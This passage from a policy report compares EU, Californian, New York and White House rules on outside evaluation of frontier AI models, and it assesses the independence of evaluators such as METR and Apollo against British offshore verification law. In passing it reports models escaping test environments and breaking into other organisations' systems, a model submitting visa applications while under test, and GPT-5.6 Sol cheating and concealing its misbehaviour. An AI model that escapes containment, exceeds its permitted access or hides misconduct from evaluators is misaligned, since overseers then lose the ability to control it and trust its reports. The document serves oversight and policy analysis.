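The developer should send the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the market, with no redactions except those required by national security law. But a developer acting in good faith may send it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version without delay. The interim version must include the reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. It can omit the section with the evaluators' reports, so the AI Office may first read them three weeks after the public has begun using the model. The AI Office does not approve releases. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable and, if they are not, must reduce them or hold the model back.

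Developers must update the report when something materially undermines their reasons for proceeding, and at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions. For each update, the developer must do another full risk assessment, but need not repeat parts that are still sound. If a deliberate change to the model prompted the update, the developer must finish the assessment before releasing the changed version.

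After release, a signatory must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model counts as similarly safe. The evaluators should get the most capable version on the market and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The signatory publishes its criteria for choosing among applicants, so groups with no existing relationship with it can at least apply. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

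### Who signed, and how the Commission can enforce the Act

At the start of August 2026, the European Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Most of the signatories are too small for that chapter to matter to them. The chairs and vice-chairs who wrote it assumed that only 5 to 15 companies worldwide would fall under the rules on systemic risk.

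Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list of signatories. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with Article 55 and show the Commission that it does so by other adequate means. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps. Meta could argue that internal tests are enough because Article 55 does not mention outsiders, but it would have to persuade the Commission.

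The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, using access through an interface or to the source code. It can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In early December these powers had been in force for four months, too short a time to show how the Commission will treat a developer that skips outside evaluation.

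Enforcement also depends on people who can read a model report critically. In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs urged the Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and recruit as aggressively as the UK AI Security Institute.

### California: disclosure without a duty to hire

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. The act places its heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, defined as those whose revenues, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

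A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk, which the act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The framework must cover how the developer approaches "using third parties" to assess these risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Before or when it deploys a new frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could state in its framework that it uses no outside evaluators, and later report that none took part, without breaking the law.

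But the act makes voluntary promises harder to break. A large developer must comply with its own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework promises outside testing of every new frontier model, the company must have that testing done until it changes the framework. It can change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months, but no outsider has to check them.

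California nearly imposed a real audit duty. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year from January 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and reported on the developer's compliance with the law, any failures and its internal controls. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy of the report and give the attorney general the full text on request. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones.

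A July 2025 draft of SB 53 revived the audit in weaker form. It would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year from 2030 to check whether they were following their own safety protocols. SB 1047's audit was stricter because it would have tested developers against duties in the statute, rather than mainly against commitments they had written themselves. Legislators removed the audit from SB 53 before the final votes, and Newsom signed the bill a year after vetoing SB 1047. Unlike the final act, even the draft would have provided for an outsider who could contradict a developer's account of itself.

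### New York and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amended act largely copies SB 53. It uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, requires the same kind of published framework, and does not require developers to hire an evaluator. New York adds a shorter deadline for incident reports, an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

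Congress could pre-empt both state laws, because a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and told officials to draft federal legislation that would override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the two acts stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. SB 53 allows California to let developers report incidents under a designated federal scheme instead of the state's own.

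### Which models the thresholds cover

The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American states', and recent models fall between the two. A common estimate of training compute multiplies the number of a model's parameters (its adjustable weights) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training data, and then by six. Each token takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to correct the weights. Take a hypothetical model with 300 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens:

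6 × (3 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 5.4 × 10^25 operations

SB 53's total includes the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. The hypothetical model might develop as follows.

| Stage | Operations added | Running total | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (California, New York)? |
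|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 5.4 × 10^25 | 5.4 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning before release | 2.7 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Further training to make a successor | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.11 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The successor counts as a frontier model under California law even though its additional training was the smaller part of the total. If a developer instead trains a new model from scratch, the total starts again from zero.

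On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10^26 operations. If Kaplan's figures cover everything that SB 53 counts, most of the year's Claude models were not frontier models under California law, and Anthropic would have had no duty to publish a transparency report for them or to disclose how far outside evaluators took part. If the figures leave out later training, or the training of earlier models on which some of these were built, a few may exceed 10^26 operations.

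Anthropic would remain a large frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold. But SB 53's main duties apply to frontier models, so the developer's status does not bring its smaller models under the act, though Anthropic could still publish reports on them voluntarily. Outsiders cannot easily check the count, because transparency reports need not state a model's training compute. Kaplan added that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high.

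The same models would probably fall under the EU rules, since the European threshold is a tenth of SB 53's 10^26 operations. Under the AI Act's preamble, the total also includes the computing used to generate synthetic training data, which SB 53 does not list. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities justify it.

Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years and 3.7 × 10^24 after three, when it would no longer trigger even the EU's presumption. The chapter's chairs and vice-chairs feared instead that the threshold would cover too many models. They cited estimates that hundreds would exceed 10^25 within a few years, many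 of them well behind the frontier. Both problems can occur at once because compute is only a rough measure of what a model can do. The Commission can revise its threshold without a new statute. In California, a state department must recommend changes each year from 2027, but legislators have to enact them.

### Incident reports

All three sets of rules require developers to report certain accidents to the authorities, though not to tell their outside evaluators.

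| Rules | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights or their escape | 5 days |
| EU Code | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |
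| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The EU deadlines start when the developer learns that its model was involved, and they also apply when it reasonably suspects that the model was the cause. The developer must send updates at least every four weeks while the case is unresolved, and a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it.

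California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Stolen or altered model weights and loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

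Several incidents in 2026 show how much SB 53's reporting rules leave out. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of Claude models breaking into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents in which models went beyond their test environments. SB 53 did not require developers to report these incidents if nobody was hurt and no model deceived its developer. Under the EU Code, a developer would have to consider whether the break-ins were serious cybersecurity breaches and, if so, report them within five days.

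Another case seems to fit neither set of rules. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said that an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. The incident led the Super Intelligence Force, the Trump administration's AI task force, to take its first action, telling developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). That instruction covers incidents that the state laws miss, but it is not a law.

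### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of the six companies that have pledged to hire auditors signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The two-page accord is voluntary, but Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Its text leaves open the possibility of turning the commitments into law later.

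Mascellino describes four layers. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including biological, chemical and cyber risks, during training and deployment, and keep it from getting into other systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work, and so does an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

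The companies agreed on a timetable at a meeting with the task force on 3 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that by 31 December 2026 each company would form an internal team, hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" and announce how it planned to introduce its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

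In that order, a company hires its auditor up to a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor's task also differs between the two descriptions. Checking whether a company's controls work is a systems audit that an accounting or cybersecurity firm might do with technical help. Monitoring the safety of models is closer to what METR or the UK institute does, and requires access to the models. Companies could hire quite different firms depending on which description they follow.

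Published accounts of the accord give no definition of independence, no qualifications for auditors, no minimum access and no duty to publish findings. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the accord's loophole "giant", and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues for rules that would stop careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. Both pieces are by people who audit technology companies and stand to gain from formal standards, but the danger is real. If companies can choose any auditor and define the job themselves, a cheap, undemanding audit satisfies the accord as well as a thorough one.

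The accord covers some companies that the EU Code does not. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not on the Commission's list of Code signatories. Microsoft and Amazon signed the Code but not the accord. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed both, as did xAI if SpaceX's signature counts for it.

### The rules against the four offshore tests

The table marks each instrument on what it requires of outside examination. A developer may do more in practice.

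| Instrument | Independence | Scope | Timing | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Largely met: no financial, operational or management dependence | Partly met: tests for each systemic risk, but no say for evaluators over the list of risks | Partly met: before release and after material changes, but not necessarily during training or before internal use | Partly met: available reports go to the AI Office, but no duty to answer each recommendation |
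| SB 53 | Not met: no outside evaluator required | Not met: the developer chooses what outsiders examine, if anything | Not met: disclosure is due by release, but no examination | Not met: no duty to act on outside findings unless the developer's own framework creates one |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not met, as in SB 53 | Not met, as in SB 53 | Not met, as in SB 53 | Not met, as in SB 53 |
| White House accord | Unclear: requires independence but gives no known test of it | Unclear: the company's controls, possibly its models | Unclear: a date for hiring, none for the audit | Partly met: a board committee must see that the company fixes problems, but no regulator is involved |

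Executive Order 14409 and the CAISI agreements would fail all four tests as requirements, because a developer can decline to take part.

The Code's mark for independence needs some qualification because the Code addresses a different danger from the British rule. It excludes financial dependence but, unlike offshore law, has no express rule about an assessor's past responsibility for the work being assessed. Someone who had helped design a model's safeguards and then joined an outside evaluator could test those safeguards, unless the evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy prevented it.

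The accord is more demanding than offshore law about who receives the findings. An auditor's report under the accord goes to a committee of the board, whereas an offshore verifier's findings must reach a suitable level of the duty holder's management. But a duty holder that ignores its verifier can be prosecuted, and the accord provides no penalty for a company whose board fails to act on the report.

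## How independent the evaluators are

The EU Code and the White House accord both ask for independent evaluators, but an evaluator can be independent in four ways. It may have had no part in making what it evaluates, take no money from the company it examines, choose for itself what to examine, or publish its findings without asking permission. An evaluator can be independent in some of these ways and not others. For example, METR doesn't charge developers, but it has let OpenAI approve reports before publication. A consultancy paid a full commercial fee may have had no part in designing the model.

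The only strict independence rule in British offshore law is that examiners may not judge their own work. A verifier can record reservations about what it is to examine and is entitled to information and authority, but the duty holder pays the verifier, and the public has no legal right to see the reports. An AI evaluator could therefore be paid by the developer, keep its findings private and still meet the offshore standard.

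### Who pays METR

METR lists foundations, individuals and the UK AI Security Institute among its donors. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on assessing loss of control. It refuses money from frontier developers, as well as donations made or directed by their employees. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, it accepts no compensation for its evaluations or its reviews of developers' risk assessments. It can afford this policy, since an August 2026 entry in METR's *Updates* reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over the previous six months.

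Developers do give METR free tokens, the units by which they normally charge for using a model. METR calls the amount significant and uses the tokens for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer stopped providing them, METR could buy tokens for models already on the market, but not early access to an unreleased model or a look at a company's internal incident records, because nobody sells those. A developer's power over METR comes mainly from controlling access, and a ban on fees doesn't reduce that power.

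Money from the AI industry can also reach evaluators indirectly. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces links between billionaires who invest in AI companies, the charities they fund and the evaluators those charities support. Bak-Coleman doubts that passing the money through a nonprofit removes the investors' influence, and asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. Offshore law lets an oil company pay its verifier directly, so it is less strict than the comparison implies. Bak-Coleman gives no example of a donor altering a report, and presents the problem as one of structure and public trust rather than anyone's conduct.

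Other critics worry about what the donors and staff believe. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and many of whom regard advanced AI as a possible catastrophe. A donor with shares in a developer would gain from reassuring findings, while one who expects a catastrophe may be readier to believe alarming ones. Neither the financial interest nor the belief would disqualify an offshore verifier unless it compromised the verifier's objectivity about the particular thing being examined.

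### What METR may publish

METR's publication terms have varied far more than its funding. It evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR wrote in a note that the two organisations had informally agreed that OpenAI would check the draft for confidential material and would not judge its conclusions about safety. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone. Even so, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI had the same right of approval over METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

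In its Sol report, METR disclosed that it had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way, and that the model sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI evidently let METR publish some embarrassing findings. But readers have only METR's account of how the review went, and an informal understanding might not hold if a finding threatened a product launch.

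METR gives two reasons for accepting this kind of review. Developers need to be able to share technical details with outsiders without those details spreading, so it is reasonable for them to check a draft for intellectual property included by accident. METR also wants to try ways of doing outside evaluations without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. These are good reasons for letting a company remove a trade secret, but they do not explain why it should be able to block a conclusion. METR has separated the two powers in other agreements.

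One of those agreements covered a pilot from 16 February to 16 March 2026, in which METR assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the terms. No company could veto the public report. Each received a courtesy draft a week before planned publication, and METR made minor edits in response to comments. But the companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. A company could also leave the pilot silently any time before it approved the use of its information.

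The weakest of these terms is the one that let a company withdraw without the public being told. If a fifth company had joined, seen where the assessment was heading and withdrawn, the public would have read a report on four companies and had no way to learn about the fifth. There is no evidence that this happened, but under these terms readers could not rule it out. Each company that stayed also had some leverage while METR was still deciding what to write, because it knew it could leave.

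METR acknowledged that its reliance on good relationships with developers had influenced the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety. METR still stands by its conclusions. Cutting a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing, which METR might have done with no relationship to protect. Avoiding comparisons was a greater loss, because a customer or legislator may well want to know which company controls its agents worst.

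METR's work with Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 shows how quickly the terms of an evaluator's work can change. On 22 September METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It had done the work before the model's release, in partnership with Anthropic and without payment. On 20 October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model will act on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any of it. According to the review, Anthropic redacted nothing, and its feedback led to minor changes but did not alter the reviewers' conclusions. The reviewers had begun the work under older terms and expected different ones in future.

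METR published its current approach to risk assessment on 14 October. It allows METR to tell readers whether a company has used its right to redact, and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which assesses how far AI was speeding up the company's research that month. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report includes Anthropic's explanation that the material could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they cannot check whether the evidence supports the conclusions.

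METR published a disagreement with Anthropic on the same day, two weeks before the company's stock market flotation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but concluded that the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is the best evidence so far that METR has real editorial freedom, at least over its main conclusions.

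METR also limits what its staff may say. Under the confidentiality policy it described in February 2026, they should not comment on developers based on non-public information. They may point out that a company's safety policy lacks a particular component, but outside official communications they should avoid saying, for example, that a company has nothing close to a certain level of capability. They refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Developers would probably share much less without these rules, but the rules also make the public unlikely to hear informally about anything an official report leaves out.

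### Evaluators inside the company

Since October 2026, a METR team has had access to Anthropic's systems much like an employee's, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people working in Anthropic's offices on the company's equipment. Anthropic says that it cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only within predefined categories of sensitive information, but it decides what belongs in them, so the limits depend on how broadly it reads the categories. For the assessment METR published in November, Anthropic could redact any non-public information.

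Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirements. It is less clear whether METR is operationally independent, because its team uses rooms, computers and accounts that Anthropic supplies and could take back.

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges is right about authority. A bank cannot remove its examiner, who works for a regulator with legal powers. An offshore verifier has no such powers and also works on the premises at the company's expense, but regulation 10(2) obliges the duty holder to keep giving it information.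 METR has access only as long as Anthropic is willing to grant it. But Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check. An outsider who can tell the public that a company may have crossed its own warning threshold puts some pressure on that company, even without the power to stop it.

### Apollo Research and the developer's fee

Apollo Research thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Until the field has developed better ways to fund evaluation, it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Apollo does not name its paying clients there. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the obvious candidates because Apollo is known to have worked for them, but the word "generally" means that some of this work may have been unpaid.

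Apollo has four published rules meant to keep the fee from affecting the result. It refuses work if payment depends on the outcome. Beyond payment for evaluation contracts, it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in an organisation stays out of that organisation's evaluation. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

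The rule on investments has become more important since Apollo wrote it. In January 2026 Apollo announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, which had provided its legal home, to become a public benefit corporation, an American type of for-profit company that must pursue a stated public benefit as well as its shareholders' financial interests. Such a company can raise money by selling shares. Apollo's rule would keep OpenAI from buying them while Apollo was testing OpenAI's models, but the published version does not mention an investor who owns part of both companies.

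Apollo's finances resemble an offshore verifier's more closely than METR's do. Client fees put more pressure on Apollo than on a verifier, though, because a developer that dislikes Apollo's findings can usually stop buying evaluations altogether, while a duty holder that drops a verifier must hire another, who may find the same problem. A large contract from one client could also put Apollo in conflict with the EU Code's bar on financial dependence. The AI Office held a workshop on what independence and qualifications should mean in practice, the subject of the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

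Apollo does not promise to publish everything it finds. Each new project starts at Apollo's highest level of secrecy, and anyone who wants to share it more widely has to justify that. Apollo's reason is that some research on dangerous behaviour could help someone cause harm. The precaution is sensible, but it leaves the public dependent on Apollo's judgement as well as its clients'.

Other proposals would make evaluators less dependent on their customers. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and insufficient. It recommends a common fund, started by the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, and paid into by frontier developers. No single company could punish an evaluator by withholding a fee, but the industry would still be paying, and the evaluators' independence would depend heavily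 on who chose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to provide accreditation and funding. It argues that safety claims now rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select. That claim leaves out the government units and METR's uninvited tests of Chinese models, but it fits most private evaluation of closed models.

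### Evaluators who answer to governments

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI are publicly funded, so their budgets depend on ministers and officials rather than developers. Their governments also want more from AI companies than safe models, as the wider cooperation in the British memoranda shows. AISI has described third-party evaluators as crucial to "trusted adoption of AI". Honest evaluations can help people decide which systems to trust, but a government that hopes for rapid adoption has a reason to prefer favourable results.

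Britain once had a similar arrangement offshore. The Department of Energy oversaw safety while also promoting oil and gas production, until HSE, which had no production targets, took over safety after Piper Alpha. The UK institute's parent department promotes the technology industry, and CAISI's promotes American commerce. By the standard Britain adopted after 1988, both evaluators are in the wrong department. Moving CAISI's officials to the White House would not solve the problem, because the White House also wants American AI companies to win.

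CAISI's freedom to publish proved weak in June 2026, when officials ordered it to stop releasing reports. The UK institute has faced no comparable order, but it is part of a government department and has no statutory independence to protect it from one. Some findings, such as a working method for making a pathogen more dangerous, are legitimately kept secret for security. But when no report appears, readers cannot tell whether officials withheld it for security reasons or to spare a company embarrassment, or whether it was never finished.

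The evaluators are also not fully independent of one another. The UK institute helps fund METR, and METR advises the AI Office, which reads the reports that developers submit under the EU Code. These ties give developers no influence, but they mean that a cut in one government's budget, or a change in its priorities, could affect more than one evaluator.

### Staff who change sides

Few people can test frontier models well, and many of them learned how at the companies that make them. The UK institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind in 2024 to direct its research. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes several cases involving private evaluators. A researcher who had left OpenAI joined METR and contributed to the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. Another had advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion and contributed to the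 system card for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a report evaluating the same model for Transluce, a nonprofit research group. A member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic's research was talking to Anthropic about a job at the time.

Offshore law would treat these cases differently. It permanently bars people from judging their own past work, but not from judging everything a former employer owns. The former OpenAI employee could therefore assess OpenAI's monitoring of its agents if he had never been responsible for it. The GPT-4o case is less clear, and depends on whether advice about persuasion amounted to responsibility for any part of the model that Transluce later examined. The job talks involve no past responsibility, but they might well fail the other half of the test, because hoping for a job can compromise an examiner's objectivity.

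Under its conflict-of-interest policy, METR asks staff to write down each potential conflict and how the person contributed to the assessment. They should then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read all of this would trust the result materially less. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing any that remain. The test is broad enough to catch friendships, job offers and past employment, which a simple rule about shareholdings would miss. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to judge how a reasonable outsider would react.

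METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic. The field is so small that applying such rules strictly might leave nobody both qualified and eligible. Because the ties could still do harm, this shortage is a reason to pay for training new evaluators and to keep individuals with close ties off particular assessments.

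### The AEF-1 standard

Evaluators have tried to write common rules. One set is AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which Transluce's *Governance* dates to 4 December 2025. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve organisations that Transluce founded and chairs. It runs to about 19 pages, including a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, SecureBio and Transluce were early adopters.

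The main provisions on independence, which Bak-Coleman quotes, require that the developer has not exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator and that the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest. The checklist includes a question about whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left OpenAI last month or has a job offer from Anthropic can truthfully answer no.

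Scientific journals have long dealt with this problem. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. METR answered no to the question about simultaneous employment for the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic, but its own report disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites those disclosures as evidence. The general duty to disclose conflicts can therefore work when an evaluator takes it seriously. But the Frontier Risk Report's checklist omits the former OpenAI employee's recent job, which suggests that evaluators will not always volunteer information the form does not request.

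An assessor may also have ties to a competitor of the company it assesses. OpenAI announced in November 2026 that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI, had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The worry is that a part-owner of the assessor could gain from a harsh report or a leak, although there is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar Goodfire from the work. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with ties to a rival manufacturer join a discussion but not vote on the recommendations affected.

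An evaluator that hopes to be invited to test a developer's next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, as METR's account of its pilot suggests. No form of words can easily remove that incentive. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter that tries to reduce it, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter calls for protection against retaliation, including vexatious lawsuits, and for funding that continues after an unwelcome finding. It also calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and the same access as highly privileged employees, and for developers' redactions to be limited in time and confined to protecting interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.

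The letter also asks that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. Anthropic's choice of Accenture as an evaluator may not meet that standard, since the two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Many of the letter's signatories run or work for evaluators, so evaluators are partly setting their own standards. AEF-1 and the letter have no legal force, so a developer can hire an evaluator who follows neither.

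### Where evaluators beat the offshore standard and where they fall short

The table applies the four senses of independence to what each body does in practice, whether or not any law requires it.

| Examiner | Does not judge its own work | Takes no money from the company examined | Chooses what to examine | Publishes freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offshore verifier | Yes, by law | No | Partly: follows a scheme but can record reservations | No |
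| METR | Yes, with some close cases among its staff | Yes, apart from free tokens | Partly: limited by the access it can negotiate | Partly: terms have ranged from a veto to redaction |
| Apollo Research | Probably, though its published rules cover only financial interests | No, it generally charges | Partly: limited by contract and access | Partly: secrecy is the starting point |
| UK AI Security Institute | Probably, as an organisation | Yes | Partly: within government priorities and developers' consent | Partly: subject to the government |
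| CAISI | Probably, as an organisation | Yes | Partly: within government priorities and developers' consent | No, since the order of June 2026 |

METR meets the offshore test as an organisation, although one part of its history comes close to failing it. In September 2023 METR, then called ARC Evals, promoted responsible scaling policies, in which a developer commits to stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. Anthropic adopted such a policy, and METR now reviews risk reports that the policy requires. METR proposed the general idea but is not responsible for Anthropic's reports, so an offshore inspector would probably not object. The inspector would object if METR designed a safeguard for a developer and then assessed it. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring systems and found several new vulnerabilities. METR can report those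 vulnerabilities and later test the repairs, provided that it leaves the repairs to Anthropic.

METR exceeds the offshore standard on financial independence and publication. Offshore verifiers are all paid for their work, and none routinely publishes its opinion of a named duty holder's safety arguments. The two government units are also more financially independent than a verifier. Apollo is about as independent as a verifier, provided it doesn't assess safeguards it helped to build.

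All four lack the legal support that makes a verifier's modest independence useful. The law requires a duty holder to show a verifier its maintenance records, even inconvenient ones. METR has to request similar access as a favour, and consider how many more favours it will need. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

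## What the evaluators examine and what they leave out

An offshore verifier starts from the duty holder's list of critical elements, each with a performance standard, and can object that the list is incomplete. AI evaluators have no such list. Developers describe their safeguards in system cards and safety policies, but no law requires an outsider to check whether those descriptions are complete. Outside tests usually cover what the developer and evaluator agreed on.

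Most outside tests don't measure safeguards. A capability evaluation shows whether a model can do things such as break into a computer network or design a virus. The offshore equivalent would be measuring how much gas a module holds, which shows how bad a fire could be but not whether the deluge system works.

Capability results can support a safety claim while a model is weak, because a model that cannot help build a weapon needs no filter to stop it. This argument weakens as models improve. For example, Anthropic used to give its models a group of automated research tasks, reasoning that a model that failed them could not speed up AI research much. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model, like other recent ones, passed the human-level thresholds on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on them.

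### One system card, claim by claim

Anthropic published the Opus 5 card on 24 July 2026 and ran most of the tests it reports. The table lists nine of the main safety claims and safeguards the release relied on and shows what outside bodies contributed to each.

| Claim or safeguard | Outside examination | How |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Partial | Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, supplied two tests and graded the model's RNA designs |
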